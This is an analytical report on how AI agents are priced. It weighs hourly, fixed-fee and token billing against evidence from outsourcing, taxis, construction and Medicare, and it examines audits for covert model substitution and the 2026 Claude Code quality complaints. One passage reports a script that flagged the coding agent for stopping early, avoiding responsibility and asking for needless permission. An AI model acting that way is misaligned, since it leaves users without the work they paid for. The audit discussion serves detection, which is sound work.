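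Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer's bill falls if the contractor uses cheaper steel. An ordinary per-token price doesn't give the buyer this protection, because a provider that secretly runs a cheaper model can charge the same price per token and keep the difference.

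## Paying by the hour

An hour of an AI agent's work can mean an hour of elapsed time, an hour of the agent's running time, or the work a person would have done in an hour. The bill for the same job can differ tenfold depending on the definition, so a buyer can't judge an hourly rate without knowing which one the seller uses.

### What starts and stops the clock

Billable time is simplest to measure for voice agents. Two sellers, ElevenLabs and Retell AI, charge for the whole connection, whoever is speaking. On Retell AI's forum, a reply to beckermanyaakov's *Question about ElevenLabs v3 billing* explains that a two-minute call in which the agent speaks for 30 seconds counts as two minutes, because the software has to keep listening.

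Rounding each call up to a full minute makes very short calls more expensive. LiveKit, which supplies software for voice agents, switched from billing by the minute to billing by the second because outbound calls often reach an answering machine and end within seconds. At 10 cents a minute, a thousand ten-second calls cost $16.67 when billed by the second and $100 when each is rounded up.

Sellers of hosted agents usually charge for running time. Anthropic measures it to the millisecond, and Alibaba Cloud charges half a yuan per hour for a similar service. Both bill the model's tokens separately. Retool's *Agents billing and usage* instead lists an hourly price for each model, and the customer pays for the time even if the agent fails.

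Some customers pay for an agent to be available. In Lens' *What Is an Agent-Hour?*, a "managed" agent accrues hours from when the customer creates it until the customer deletes it, because a message or a scheduled task could arrive at any moment. An agent that exists for a week uses 168 agent-hours, even if it works for only three. Under Ag2Trust's *Billing & Pricing*, customers can choose between a cent per agent-hour and $4.99 a month for a reserved agent. Excluding the account's base fee, the reserved agent is cheaper if it runs for more than 499 hours, about two-thirds of the month.

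Cognition, which sells the programming agent Devin, charges mainly for what Devin does, and machine time is usually a small part of the total.

| Seller | Clock runs | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | From connection to disconnection | Never, but silences over ten seconds cost 95% less |
| Anthropic | While the session is running | While the agent waits for a message or for permission to use a tool |
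| Retool | From the request to the answer | While the agent waits for another agent, a login or a person's approval |
| Lens, managed agents | From creation to deletion | Never |
| Cognition | While Devin works, though actions count for more than time | While Devin waits for a reply or a test, apart from a small charge |

A runtime counter can also keep running when the agent is doing nothing. In *Agent "Total runtime" and "Estimated cost" keep increasing*, a customer posting as michael_h describes testing Retool on their own servers when the software that runs the agents failed. The display kept counting until it reached 52 minutes and $4.34, about $5 an hour, although the agent had used no tokens and called no tools. The $4.34 was an estimate, and the post doesn't show that Retool charged for it.

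### One job, ten agents

Suppose a programming job needs ten hours of an agent's running time and can be split into ten equal parts. One agent can finish it in ten hours, or ten agents working in parallel can finish it in one hour. A human programmer would need 20 hours. The table applies a rate of $5 an hour to each way of counting the hours.

| What counts as an hour | One agent | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
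| Time from start to finish | 10 hours, $50 | 1 hour, $5 |
| Running time, added up over all agents | 10 hours, $50 | 10 hours, $50 |
| Time the agents exist, if the buyer keeps them for a day | 24 hours, $120 | 240 hours, $1,200 |
| Time a person would have needed | 20 hours, $100 | 20 hours, $100 |

If the contract counts time from start to finish, a seller that uses ten agents to finish ten times faster earns a tenth as much. Unless it can charge a much higher rate for the team, it has a strong incentive to use one agent and take longer.

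Hosted services more often add up the running time of all sessions. In Alibaba Cloud's worked example, two sessions of five hours each cost as much as one of ten hours. The buyer gets a faster result for the same price, and the seller has no reason to avoid running agents in parallel. But the seller can also profit from duplicated work. Suppose a job takes ten hours, plus 12 minutes for each agent to read the existing code. One agent runs for 10.2 hours, while ten agents run for a total of 12. At $5 an hour, the buyer of the ten-agent run pays $60 instead of $51 and gets the result in 72 minutes. That may be a good deal, but the extra $9 is wasted if the buyer didn't need the result that day.

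An hourly bill also depends on whether the vendor charges for waiting. Retool charges for every subagent, an agent that another agent starts to do part of the job, but not for the main agent's time while the subagents work. If it did, a main agent that waited an hour for ten subagents to each do an hour of work would add an eleventh hour to the bill.

Running many phone calls at once can raise the rate per minute. ElevenLabs normally charges 8 cents a minute, but calls beyond the number a customer's plan allows at once are billed at a "burst" rate of 16 cents.

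### Human hours

Sellers like to compare an agent's hourly price with a wage. Paoletti (2025), in *The true cost of AI agents*, makes Retool's case for hourly pricing by pointing out that a mid-level analyst costs $50–80 an hour. The comparison only works if the agent and the analyst do similar amounts of work in an hour. agent.ceo charges $1.00 per hour of active computing (*Billing and Pricing*) and asserts elsewhere that an agent running for an hour has done "roughly an hour of productive work".

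In *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026), Cognition explains that agents take detours, recover from setup failures and write reports that a programmer working alone wouldn't bother with. It therefore has a language model review each finished session and estimate how long a person would have taken to produce the same result. To test the estimates, Cognition asked 126 users how long they would have needed for 258 sessions. On the 233 sessions it kept for the final test, about half of the estimates were within a factor of two of the users' answers.

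That is too rough for billing a single job, though the errors partly cancel over thousands of jobs. The estimates also seem cautious, since the users' own estimates added up to 1.4 times as much. But some users gave theirs in interviews with Cognition, which may have led them to guess high. Cognition uses the figure to show customers what they are getting, not to calculate the bill. A seller that charged for human hours would have to estimate how many hours to bill.

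### Slow work and cheap hours

A seller paid by the hour earns more when the work takes longer, but how much more depends on the rest of the bill. In Anthropic's worked example, an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5 costs 70.5 cents, with 8 cents for the hourly charge and the rest for tokens. If the same work took two hours and used the same number of tokens, the bill would rise by only 11%. If the hourly rate covered everything, taking twice as long would double the bill.

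Speed also costs the seller money. Anthropic charges double its usual token price for a faster version of Opus 5.5, and half price for requests it can process in batches and return later. Suppose a seller buys tokens from Anthropic and charges customers $5 an hour, tokens included. A job takes one hour and $4 worth of tokens in fast mode, or two hours and $2 worth at the usual speed. The seller makes $1 on the fast job and $8 on the slow one, but the slow job costs the buyer $10 instead of $5 and takes an extra hour.

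A seller on a fixed hourly rate can also save on computing by using a smaller model, without slowing down the work. When an agent answers a shop's phone, for example, the caller largely determines how long the call lasts. If a four-minute call brings in 40 cents, the seller keeps 28 cents with a model that costs 12 cents and 38 cents with a smaller one that costs 2 cents. If the smaller model misunderstands the caller and has to ask again, the call gets longer and the seller earns still more, at least until callers start hanging up and the shop looks for another supplier.

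Billing separately for the model removes most of this temptation, because the buyer gets the saving from using a cheaper model. Retool's method is a partial remedy because its invoice lists the time spent on each model, so a seller that switched to a cheaper one would have to charge the lower rate or lie.

A smaller problem is that customers pay for the time an agent spends waiting for tools. Retool charges while an agent waits for a slow database, and it advises customers to make their tools faster. That is reasonable when the customer owns the database, but a seller that supplies the tools itself would earn more by leaving them slow.

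Activant's *The Digital Payroll* (2026) argues that per-minute prices reward long, unproductive phone calls. Activant is an investment firm that backed the billing company Metronome. In the same paper, Parloa, which sells customer-service agents, counters that if calls shrink from eight minutes to four under a price per outcome, the bill stays the same and the seller keeps the whole gain. At 10 cents a minute, the buyer's bill would instead fall from 80 cents to 40. But the seller would lose half its revenue, so it has little reason to shorten calls, and the buyer may never get the saving.

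These are incentives, and the price lists are not evidence that any seller has acted on them by slowing an agent down. There is more evidence about people who charge for their time.

### What happened in software outsourcing

Companies that outsource programming usually pay either an hourly rate or a fixed price. Several studies have compared the two using records from Indian software vendors.

*Contracts in Offshore Software Development* examined 93 projects by one large vendor and found that the choice of contract significantly affected the vendor's profit. Uncertain requirements, team size and staff shortages helped explain which contract a project had, so the hourly and fixed-price projects were different kinds of work from the start.

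Earlier research had found that hourly contracts were more profitable for vendors on average. Gopal and Sivaramakrishnan (2008), also using data on 93 projects, estimated what determined the vendor's profit under each type of contract. They found that vendors did better with a fixed price on larger, longer projects with larger teams. They attribute this to the vendor knowing things the client doesn't. A vendor that knows it can finish a big job cheaply can quote a price based on what the client expects the job to cost, and keep the difference. Under an hourly contract, its efficiency would only reduce the bill. Vendors did better with an hourly rate when programmers were likely to leave partway through, probably because the client then paid for some of the disruption.

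Anandasivam Gopal and Balaji Koka compared 100 projects in *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality* (2010) and found that quality was higher under fixed prices. This is surprising because a fixed price seems to encourage quality shading, which means cutting costs by lowering quality in ways the contract does not measure. Gopal and Koka argue that the vendor put better-trained people on fixed-price projects because it would have to pay for any overrun.

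Suppose, for example, that a job takes 100 hours, plus time to correct mistakes. A less trained team costs the vendor $20 an hour and spends 40 hours on corrections, while a better-trained team costs $24 an hour and spends 10.

| | Less trained team | Better-trained team |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours | 140 | 110 |
| Vendor's cost | $2,800 | $2,640 |
| Vendor's profit at $40 an hour | $2,800 | $1,760 |
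| Vendor's profit at a fixed $5,000 | $2,200 | $2,360 |

The vendor makes $1,040 more by sending the weaker team under the hourly contract, because the client pays for the corrections. Under the fixed price, the vendor sends the stronger team because it has to pay for corrections itself. Gopal and Koka also found that better quality was associated with higher profit margins only under fixed prices, which fits this explanation.

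The explanation depends on someone finding the mistakes before the vendor finishes the job. If the client can't see a flaw until years later, the vendor saves money by leaving it in. The finding also comes from one vendor, and the hourly projects may have been harder to do well. The finding would apply to an AI agent that writes software and has to pass the buyer's tests, because a seller on a fixed price pays for every failed attempt, but it is weaker evidence about work that nobody checks.

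A good working relationship, meaning trust, flexibility and an expectation of future business, can also protect clients who pay by the hour. Gopal and Koka, in *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance*, studied 105 projects and found that such a relationship improved quality only in hourly contracts and the vendor's profit only in fixed-price ones. In each case, the benefit went to the side that bore more of the risk. A shop that signs up for a voice agent online has no such relationship, although it can leave more easily than a client with half-finished software.

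### Taxi drivers and passengers who don't know the way

Researchers can't tell from the outsourcing records whether a vendor padded its hours, because nobody knows how long each job should have taken. Overcharging is easier to detect in taxi rides, where a researcher can record the route and work out the correct fare.

*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) describes an experiment with 348 taxi rides in Athens. Some passengers named their destination in Greek. Others said, in Greek, that they didn't know the city, and a third group said so in English, which suggested that they didn't know the fare rules either. Passengers travelled the same route within minutes of each other. Drivers took those who said they didn't know the city on detours about twice as long as the others. Most drivers were honest, but about one in five English speakers paid too much, mostly because the driver manipulated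 the fare, compared with only about 5% of Greek speakers.

The drivers preferred detours to traffic jams because the meter made detours more profitable. It charged €0.66 per kilometre when the taxi was moving faster than 16 kilometres an hour, and about €0.18 per minute when it was slower. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011) estimated that, after fuel, a minute of detour earned the driver €0.37 and a minute in traffic €0.16. A seller of AI agents that charges for both tokens and time faces a similar choice, and at prices like Anthropic's it would gain far more from extra tokens than from extra minutes.

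In a second experiment, passengers on 256 rides all said they were from out of town and asked for a receipt, and half also said their employer would repay the fare. Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2013), in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, found that this remark raised the rate of overcharging from 22.7% to 35.2%, mainly among male passengers, but had no detectable effect on detours. A false surcharge costs the driver nothing, while a detour uses fuel and annoys a passenger in a hurry, even one who isn't paying. Similarly, an employee running an agent on a company account is likely to complain about a slow agent but not about an inflated bill.

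Monitoring doesn't completely remove the incentive. *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi, 2021) compared New York taxis with Uber, which tracks each trip and lets passengers rate the driver. Taxi drivers took detours of about 7% on airport routes, and longer ones with non-local passengers. Uber drivers were more likely to take detours to or from the airport when high demand had raised the price.

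Tang (2020), in *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision*, found that each New York driver took dishonest detours either almost always or almost never. If AI sellers are similar, a buyer could learn a lot about one by checking a handful of jobs. Because an AI company applies the same settings to many customers, its behaviour should be even more consistent, unless it treats informed customers differently, as the Athens drivers did.

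### Why hours reveal less than they used to

Clients have tolerated hourly billing partly because hours gave them a rough idea of how much work an expert had done. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos argue that AI is making hours a less reliable guide. A report that once took a team several weeks may now take one consultant a few hours, plus computing and supervision that the client never sees. Another report may need much more human work and look the same. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos conclude that, under the informativeness principle, contracts should put less weight on hours.

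Hourly billing also discourages experts from using AI openly. Suppose a law firm charges $400 an hour and reviewing a contract takes ten hours. If AI cuts the time to two hours, the bill falls from $4,000 to $800. The firm would have to charge $2,000 an hour to earn as much as before, and few clients would accept that. The firm could avoid the tool, switch to a fixed fee, or use the tool and still bill for ten hours.

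Consulting firms have begun to move away from hourly billing. McKinsey disclosed in November 2025 that about a quarter of its global fees came from outcome-based pricing. Krishnan Chandrasekhar, who leads PwC's US tax practice, said that "time's becoming less and less of relevance" in pricing discussions, and PwC is still exploring charges based on value and outcomes. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos see these changes as consistent with their theory, though the McKinsey figure doesn't show that AI caused the change. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos expect purely hourly billing to survive in specialist advice and other work that people still do mostly by themselves.

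Hours measure an AI agent's availability better than its work. One agent may spend an hour reading a few files while another generates ten times as many tokens in the same time, and timing them to the millisecond does not distinguish them. Lens's round-the-clock charge for a managed agent works much like a flat retainer, since the customer pays the same amount however much work the agent does.

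## Fixed prices: thinner work in public contracts and cheaper models in AI

A seller paid a fixed price keeps whatever it saves, so it has a reason to find a quicker way of doing the same job and just as much reason to do a worse job. Researchers have studied how builders, defence contractors and hospitals responded to fixed prices.

### When the plans change

Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, start from the fact that building plans are never complete. A fixed price makes the contractor careful about costs, but when the plans turn out to be wrong, the two sides have to renegotiate the price before work can continue. A cost-plus contract avoids much of that renegotiation because the buyer covers the extra cost.

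Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003) give a short version of the model in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*. Before signing, the buyer chooses how detailed to make the plans and which kind of contract to use.

Suppose a building will be worth $200,000 if the plans don't change. The contractor spends $100,000 under a fixed price and $115,000 under cost-plus, where it has less reason to economise. If the plans have to change, delay and haggling reduce the building's value by $60,000 under the fixed price and $10,000 under cost-plus. The table gives the average gain, leaving out the cost of the plans and any fee.

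| Chance of a change | Fixed price | Cost-plus |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $85,000 |
| 10% | $94,000 | $84,000 |
| 30% | $82,000 | $82,000 |
| 50% | $70,000 | $80,000 |

The fixed price is better when the chance of a change is below 30%. The buyer can lower that chance by paying for more detailed plans, but detail costs more on a complicated project. Buyers therefore do better with fixed prices for simple jobs and cost-plus for jobs they expect to change.

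In the studies that Bajari and colleagues summarise, more than half of the building projects finished with changes of 2% or more. The usual causes were faulty plans, a buyer who wanted something different, and unexpected site conditions. The buyer often blames the contractor's workmanship, and the contractor blames the plans. If they can't agree on a price, many contracts let the architect order the work anyway and base the payment on the contractor's reasonable costs plus an allowance for profit. A fixed-price job can therefore become partly a cost-plus job.

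Private buyers seem to choose as the theory predicts. In Northern California between 1995 and 2000, they negotiated 44% of contracts for non-residential buildings and put only 18% out to open bidding. Negotiated contracts usually repay the contractor's costs, while bid contracts usually have fixed prices. Buyers were more likely to negotiate when a project was complicated, and tended to choose larger, more experienced contractors when they did. Public bodies put 97% of their building projects out to competitive bidding, partly because it prevents favouritism. These figures don't measure whether buyers' choices led to better projects.

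Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2006) estimated the cost of contract changes on highway-paving jobs in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*. These adaptation costs, which include disruption and renegotiation, averaged about 10% of the winning bid, or $200,000 on a $2 million job. The losses from contractors' market power and private information were much smaller. A highway department might therefore save more by improving its plans than by reducing bidders' profit margins. The researchers inferred these costs from contractors' bids using a model of the auction, so the 10% estimate depends on that model being roughly right.

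### Boeing's tanker

The US Air Force used a fixed price for a much less predictable job. In 2011 it hired Boeing to develop the KC-46, a refuelling tanker based on the 767 airliner, and capped the government's payment for development at $4.9 billion. Boeing had to cover any development costs above the cap. It has since recorded losses of more than $7 billion on the programme, including losses on building the aircraft.

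The cap protected taxpayers from most of the overrun, but not from delays and defects. Boeing was due to deliver 18 tankers by August 2017 and delivered the first in January 2019. GAO's *KC-46 Tanker Modernization* (2019) describes serious faults in the early aircraft. The cameras the operator uses to guide the refuelling boom did not show the aircraft being refuelled clearly enough in some light. The boom was also too stiff for some lighter aircraft. Boeing agreed to fix the cameras at its own expense, but the Air Force had to pay for a new boom design because the original met the agreed specification.

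Brown and colleagues worried that a fixed price would lead to a mediocre tanker. The early faults are consistent with that, but they don't show that Boeing skimped on the work. New military aircraft also have faults under cost-plus contracts, and a company losing billions was clearly spending a great deal. Boeing's executives have since said they want to avoid fixed-price development, so the Air Force may have to pay more or change the contract type next time.

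### Savings that the contract cannot forbid

In Bajari and Tadelis's model, a fixed price causes trouble when the two sides have to renegotiate. In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny study a problem that can arise even without renegotiation. They ask whether a government should run a prison itself or pay a company a fixed price to run it. The contract can specify the size of a cell, but not how well guards will handle a fight.

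The company can look for ways to cut costs and ways to improve quality. Suppose it can save $1,000 by shortening a guard's training, and the extra violence does $3,000 of harm. The company keeps the $1,000 and bears little of the harm, so it cuts the training. Now suppose it could spend $2,500 developing a better way to calm prisoners, worth $4,000 to the public. It would have to ask the government for more money to introduce the method. If they split the $4,000 equally, the company gets $2,000 and loses $500, so it doesn't develop the method.

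A private company therefore has too much reason to cut costs and too little to improve quality. Government employees have weak incentives to do either, because they need approval for any change and receive little of the benefit. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny conclude that contracting out works best when cost-cutting does little damage to quality, or when a company that lets quality fall loses business to competitors. Prisons face little of this competitive pressure because prisoners cannot leave for a better one.

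An AI agent's customers can usually leave if quality falls, but they have to notice first. For example, a seller that charges a shop a fixed fee could stop its agent from double-checking delivery addresses. The shop might hear about the first lost parcel weeks later and blame the courier.

### Medicare's fixed price per patient

The largest test of these ideas took place in American hospitals. Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people, used to repay hospitals' reasonable costs. From October 1983 it phased in a fixed payment for each stay, based on about 470 diagnosis-related groups:

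payment = base rate × weight of the patient's group

With a base rate of $3,000, Medicare paid the hospital $4,500 for a patient in a group weighted 1.5, whether the patient stayed six days or ten. It adjusted the rate for local wages and paid extra for exceptionally expensive cases.

*Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation of the DRG-Based Prospective Payment System* (Kahn, Keeler and colleagues, 1990) examined the records of 14,012 patients with heart failure, a heart attack, pneumonia, a stroke or a broken hip. Hospital stays became 24% shorter after the payment system took effect. *Prospective Payment System and Impairment at Discharge* (Kosecoff, Kahn and colleagues, 1990), from the same project, examined patients' condition when they left and counted them as unstable if they still had an important medical problem.

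| | 1981–82 | 1985–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 16.1% | 12.6% |
| Died within 30 days of admission | 16.5% | 15.4% |
| Died within 180 days of admission | 29.6% | 29.0% |
| Unstable, among patients discharged home | 10% | 15% |

Deaths in hospital are a misleading measure, because a patient who leaves sooner is more likely to die somewhere else. The 30-day and 180-day figures, which avoid this problem and are adjusted for how ill patients were on arrival, show no increase in deaths.

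However, patients did go home in worse condition, and 16% of unstable patients died within 90 days of discharge, compared with 10% of stable ones. If instability caused that whole difference, five more unstable patients in every hundred would mean about 0.3 more deaths per hundred. General improvements in medicine could easily have hidden an effect that small. Comparing two periods cannot separate the effect of the payment rule from the effects of everything else that changed between them, and stays were already getting shorter before 1983.

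Researchers also disagreed about recovery after hospital. *The Care of Elderly Patients with Hip Fracture* (Fitzgerald, Moore and Dittus, 1988) studied one hospital, where the average stay fell from 21.9 to 12.6 days and the share of patients still in a nursing home a year later rose from 9% to 33%. In Kahn and colleagues' national sample, the share with long nursing-home stays rose by only about one percentage point. The results may differ partly because the national sample covered five conditions and hip patients depend more than most on physiotherapy, but the single hospital was probably also unusual.

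David Cutler (1995) used a better comparison in *The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes under Prospective Payment*. The new rates cut some hospitals' average prices more than others', so he could compare hospitals during the same years. Where prices fell, more of the deaths happened in hospital or soon after discharge, but the share of patients who died within a year was no higher. The payment change may have brought forward some deaths among patients who were already very ill.

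### Recoding the patients

A hospital could also earn more by changing the patient's recorded diagnosis. For *Accuracy of Diagnostic Coding for Medicare Patients under the Prospective-Payment System* (1988), Hsia, Krushat and colleagues had experts recode 7,050 records from 239 hospitals. The hospitals had put 20.8% of patients in the wrong payment group. Of those errors, 61.7% favoured the hospital, whereas honest mistakes should favour the hospital and Medicare about equally.

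By 1988 the error rate had fallen to 14.7%, and the errors no longer clearly favoured hospitals, according to a follow-up by Hsia and colleagues. Hospitals may have become more accurate because Medicare was checking. They may also have learned to write records that supported the higher payment, which a review of the paperwork would not detect.

A rule change that year gave Leemore Dafny a clearer test in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005). Many diagnoses had a higher-paid group for patients who had complications or were at least 70. Medicare dropped the age criterion, which widened the price gap between many of the paired groups. Hospitals, especially for-profit ones, responded mainly by recording more patients in the groups whose prices had risen most. Dafny found little sign that they admitted more of those patients, and no sign that they treated them more intensively or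 better.

Some of the recoding was probably legitimate. When Medicare repaid costs, a hospital gained little by listing every complication, so the old records may have left some out. But Medicare paid more for many of these patients without getting more care. A seller that charges different fixed prices for simple and complicated refunds could similarly earn more without doing more work if its own agent decided which refunds were complicated.

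### Flat fees for AI

A subscription to an AI agent is a fixed price for a month's work. Suppose a subscriber pays $100 a month, and the computing costs the seller $60 at high reasoning effort and $40 at medium. The table compares the seller's profit from the subscription with the profit it would make by selling the same tokens at cost plus 25%.

| Payment | Profit at high effort | Profit at medium effort |
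|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $40 | $60 |
| Tokens at cost plus 25% | $15 | $10 |

Lower effort raises profit by half under the subscription and cuts it by a third under token pricing. Some subscribers may leave in response, but in this example the seller still earns more unless over a third of them cancel.

Heavy users make the incentive much stronger. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) describes a customer who paid $400 for Claude Code subscriptions and whose usage for a month would have cost $42,121 at the token prices on Amazon's Bedrock service, about 105 times as much. The $42,121 is a list price, not Anthropic's cost, and few customers use so much. But even if computing cost a tenth of the list price, Anthropic would have lost more than $3,800 on that customer.

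Sellers can limit such losses openly by capping usage. In March 2026 Anthropic made subscribers use up their five-hour allowances faster during weekday peak hours, and VentureBeat reports that the company expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. Customers can see a cap and decide whether to pay more or leave, but they can't as easily detect that an agent has started reasoning less.

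Under a posted token price, a provider can increase its profit by secretly running a cheaper model on only some requests. Suppose it charges $10 per million tokens and spends $8 to produce them. If it answers a tenth of requests with a model that costs 80 cents per million, its average cost falls to $7.28 and its profit rises by 36%.

### Contracts based on a statistical test

A buyer may not need to know which model the seller runs if the payment makes the better model more profitable for the seller. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) shows how to set such a payment. An automatic evaluator scores each answer, and the payment depends on the score. This resembles a fee due only on success, but the buyer sets the fee by calculating how well the score distinguishes good models from bad ones.

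The simplest version has two models and a test that each answer passes or fails. The test makes a false positive when the weak model passes and a false negative when the strong model fails. The seller will choose the strong model if the payment for a pass is at least

payment = extra cost of the strong model ÷ (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

Suppose the strong model costs 5 cents per answer and the weak one 1 cent. The strong model passes 90% of the time.

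| Weak model passes | Payment per pass | Average payment for the strong model | Seller's profit with either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 20 cents | 18 cents | 13 cents |
| 30% of the time | 6.7 cents | 6 cents | 1 cent |

At these payments the seller earns the same with either model, so a slightly higher payment would make the strong one more profitable. With the better test, the buyer pays two-thirds less. With a flat payment of 6 cents per answer, the seller would make 5 cents using the weak model and 1 cent using the strong one.

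The formula requires the difference in cost, which a buyer rarely knows. Saig and colleagues therefore design cost-robust contracts, which work for any costs within a range. If the buyer knows only that the strong model costs at most 8 cents more, it can double the payments in the table and be sure they are high enough. In tests using language-model benchmarks, cost-robust contracts were only slightly more expensive than contracts based on the true costs.

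The buyer still has to know how often each model would pass the test on the buyer's kind of work. A seller could also have a model the buyer has never heard of that passes cheaply.

### Audits of the model behind the name

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines model substitution as a provider covertly using a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. For example, a provider could replace the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with the 70-billion-parameter version. It could also quantize the advertised model, which means storing its numbers less precisely so it needs less memory.

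*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared commercial services with the original Llama models released by Meta. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers with a statistically different pattern. A software error or an openly quantized model could also change the pattern, so the result does not show that 11 companies were cheating.

Evidence against some resellers is stronger. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 17 unofficial services that offer well-known companies' models, often to people who cannot buy them directly. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. About 46% of the tests failed to confirm the model's identity. These results are not evidence about the companies that develop the models.

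A provider that substitutes on only some requests is harder to catch. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for how many questions an auditor needs:

questions = ln(1 ÷ acceptable chance of missing it) ÷ (share of requests substituted × chance of recognising a substitute)

An auditor who recognises half of a cheaper model's answers needs about 60 questions to have a 95% chance of catching a provider that substitutes that model on 10% of requests. An auditor who recognises a fifth of them needs about 150. The share recognised has to be well above 5%, because about 5% of genuine answers are also flagged as substitutes in the tests.

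The chance of detecting a quantized substitute varied with the question and the model. In one experiment, researchers compared a small Qwen model stored at 16 bits per number with a 4-bit version. They could reliably tell the two apart by asking the right questions, but found no general rule for predicting when an audit would work.

Honest providers may use different temperatures, repetition penalties or hidden default instructions, and an audit that ignores this will wrongly flag some of them. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead looks for a few answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give at any temperature. Occasional substitution adds such answers, whereas a change of temperature makes the whole batch more or less likely.

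The researchers tested this method on real services, using 143,955 responses, 26 honest endpoints (the addresses where a service answers requests) and six substitute models. With 200 requests, tests that tolerated the same range of honest settings had no power to detect 10% substitution. Testing many honest endpoints matters because an audit with a 5% false-alarm rate would, on average, wrongly flag one or two of the 26.

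A provider can also try to recognise the auditor's questions and use the advertised model only for those. Signed records from protected hardware would be better evidence, as with token counts, but the provider would have to agree to supply them.

### The complaints about Claude Code

A seller could keep the advertised model but make it reason less, which an audit that checks for a different model would not detect. In early 2026, many users suspected Anthropic of doing this with Claude Code.

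The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group. On April 2 Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls, and concluded that the agent had become unfit for complex engineering. According to Claw Times, which relays a report in The Register, the average number of times the agent read code before an edit had fallen from 6.6 to two. A script that flagged the agent for stopping early, avoiding responsibility or asking for needless permission raised no alarms before March 8 and about ten a day by the end of the month.

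Anthropic had made several changes by then, and more followed.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| February 9 | Claude Opus 4.6 starts deciding for itself how long to reason |
| March 4 | Default effort falls from high to medium |
| March 26 | A bug starts deleting earlier reasoning in some sessions (fixed April 10) |
| April 7 | High effort returns for business plans and for users who pay by the token |
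| April 16 | A new instruction limits the text the agent writes (withdrawn April 20) |
| April 20–24 | High effort returns for individual subscribers |

Laurenzo estimated that reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed this in a reply posted as bcherny. He said that Claude Code had stopped showing the reasoning, so an analysis of locally stored records could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. His objection does not apply to the number of times the agent read code before an edit, so that count is better evidence of a real change.

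The lower default probably didn't cause everything Laurenzo measured. The estimated fall in reasoning came before March 4, and *The Claude Code Nerf* reports that Laurenzo's team had already been using maximum effort for some time, which would have overridden the default. Letting the model decide how long to reason is a more plausible cause, and Cherny later conceded that the model had sometimes done no reasoning on a turn. But the sessions came from one team, and changes in its work could also have affected the figures.

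Some of the other evidence was weak. One widely shared post reported that Opus 4.6's score on a test called BridgeBench had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. VentureBeat reports that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks included both times, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions another possibility, that users had grown used to the tool and begun to notice its flaws.

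Anthropic eventually confirmed that quality had fallen for some users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to the lower default effort, the bug and the limit on text. The company had lowered the default because high effort sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen. In its own tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but was much faster on most tasks. It now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff". In one evaluation, the limit on text lowered performance by 3%.

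### Incentive or misjudgment?

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret the first two changes in the table as raising Anthropic's profit at users' expense. That is consistent with what happened to subscribers, who paid the same monthly fee for less reasoning. The release notes in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* announced medium effort for Max and Team plans, which are subscriptions. The order in which customers got high effort back is also at least partly consistent with this interpretation, because a company trying to save on computing would restore it last for customers who don't pay for extra tokens. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) shows that customers paying by the token were among those who got high effort back on April 7. Individual subscribers waited about two weeks longer, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026*.

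But the April 7 entry also shows that token-paying customers had been on medium effort, which would have reduced Anthropic's revenue from them. There is also an innocent explanation for treating subscribers differently. Their plans have usage limits, so an agent that reasons less lets them do more work before reaching the limit. Cherny said users had complained about how many tokens Claude Code used.

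Scarce computing power might give Anthropic a reason to save tokens on every plan, since it could use the capacity to serve other customers. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes widespread speculation that the company was short of capacity. Anthropic later acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). It also said that it never intentionally degrades its models, and its staff denied doing so to manage demand.

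The bug is poor evidence of a cost-saving motive. It deleted earlier reasoning on every turn, which kept breaking the cache, so the same work needed more full-price processing. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits unexpectedly fast.

Anthropic announced the new default, medium effort, in the release notes and in a message inside the program, but some users still missed it. *The Claude Code Nerf* incorrectly says that no release notes mentioned the change.

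The public record confirms that the lower setting gave some customers worse results, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic lowered it to save money. Internal records of the decision could help settle that. So could a comparison of effort settings across payment plans, if Anthropic had changed them for no other reason.

The complaints led Anthropic to restore high effort, even though that used more computing. But the users who complained were unusually expert and kept detailed records. Anthropic says most users stayed on medium effort even after it added notices explaining how to change the setting. Many may have been satisfied with it, while others may not have noticed they were getting less. A large customer on a flat fee could write the effort level into its contract, but that would give limited protection if the model still determined how long it reasoned.

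## Paying per outcome: what counts as a result in customer service

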